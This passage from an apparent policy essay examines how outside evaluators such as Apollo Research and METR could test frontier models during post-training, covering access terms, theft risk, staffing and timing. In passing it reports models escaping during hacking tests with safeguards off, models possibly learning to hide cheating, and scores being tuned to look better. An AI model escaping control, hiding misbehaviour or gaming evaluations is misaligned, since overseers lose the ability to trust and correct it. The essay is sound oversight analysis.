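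OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their own training or the systems that control them.
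- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring system records. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the training run and choose its own priorities within it. It is unclear whether the run is still going. If it has finished, METR can learn how its methods work on real training data but can no longer change that run.

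Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. In the schedule above, four months would cover all of post-training and two-thirds of the initial run. Apollo gave no start date, so its pilot is unlikely to finish before mid-March 2027.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the access over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't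 be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the work itself but concluded that the programme did not meet the September pledge. This seems fair, because an employee who couldn't read internal messages or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do their job.

Even so, the agreements provide for much more than a review two weeks before launch. Apollo can publish its conclusions even when they are unfavourable. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.

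Neither of the two companies has named a government institute among its evaluators. The groups with the deepest access are private, and the agencies with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks still mostly get to test a model only once it is a launch candidate.

### What stands in the way

Developers are right to worry about theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. But testers don't need a copy of a checkpoint's weights to test it. The institutes have worked through the companies' own computers since the beginning, and OpenAI's embedded assessors will use a secure environment on its premises. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that can be stated in a sentence, such as a new training method. A developer can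 protect bulk data by limiting how much leaves its machines, but it has little more than a confidentiality agreement to protect a secret that someone has already read. This is a reason to give testers freer access to checkpoints than to training methods.

The tests themselves can also do damage. The Hugging Face attack and UK AISI's July incident both happened during hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Running such tests on 12 checkpoints instead of one gives a model 12 times as many chances to escape. The short suite should therefore consist mostly of questions and tasks in sealed environments, and testers should save the riskier exercises for the full evaluations, where people are watching.

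Staffing is a harder constraint. If the five developers that work with CAISI each had a model in post-training at the same time, following all of them on the schedule above would take five teams, and those teams might be able to cover only cyber tests. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, while CAISI has $10 million a year, so private groups may be able to grow faster than CAISI.

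To save staff time, the developer could run the outside evaluators' tests itself and return the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers can and should try this right away, but considers it the weaker option because evaluators can't follow up on a surprising answer. The bigger drawback is that the developer then has the tests. By the twelfth checkpoint, it has had eleven chances to adjust the training until the scores look better, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat. Evaluators would need to withhold some tasks and run those themselves, as UK AISI did in 2024 with its privately developed tasks.

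Testing a model during post-training should delay its launch less than the current practice of testing the final checkpoint. A test of the final checkpoint holds up the launch for as long as it lasts, while an earlier test runs alongside work the developer is doing anyway. Engineers would still have to answer testers' questions, and the tests would use computers that could be training the model. A bad result could also interrupt training, but the developer would learn of the problem with weeks left to fix it, instead of in the last few days before launch.

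Early results can also mislead. As with the early o1, a low score from the middle of training is not enough to clear the finished model. Changes in bad behaviour are even harder to interpret. If cheating falls from 10% to 1% of attempts, the developer may have stopped it or may have taught the model to hide it. Testers with access to a series of checkpoints can at least see when the fall happened, while those without it would see only the 1%. Apollo proposes that developers also record each change they make during training and what prompted it.

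The last obstacle is that all this access is voluntary. Google gave UK AISI no early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nothing in the new pledges would stop a company from withholding access to a training run. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no common rules to appeal to. Companies have given outsiders more access over time, from one "near-final model" in June 2024 to the checkpoints of a whole training run in November 2026. But the largest steps came after a public scandal, and may be easier to reverse once attention moves on. Apollo's right to publish what it was refused is a modest protection, because it lets the public see when a company cuts back access.

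### The realistic form of access

Outside testers can't realistically run full evaluations continuously from the first day of training, and most of the results would be outdated or uninformative. They could realistically start earlier on the near-final candidate, but they would gain only days and would still have missed the Hugging Face incident.

The record best supports giving testers access during post-training. They would run a short test suite on a new checkpoint every week or so, using the developer's computers, and carry out one full evaluation midway and another near the end. They would still need the release version to test the safeguards.

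METR has shown that regular testing doesn't have to depend on a launch. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR has also tested how well Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents they use internally, spending three weeks on each company. An institute could ask to do the same without a new law, but it would have to persuade each company.

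Outside access should start on the day a developer first gives a model tools and sets it to work, rather than being scheduled backwards from a launch. It would then also cover models that are never released to the public. OpenAI's agents had reached that point by 8 May, which would have given an outsider nine weeks before the break-in. To use that time, the outsider would have needed the training transcripts as well as the model.
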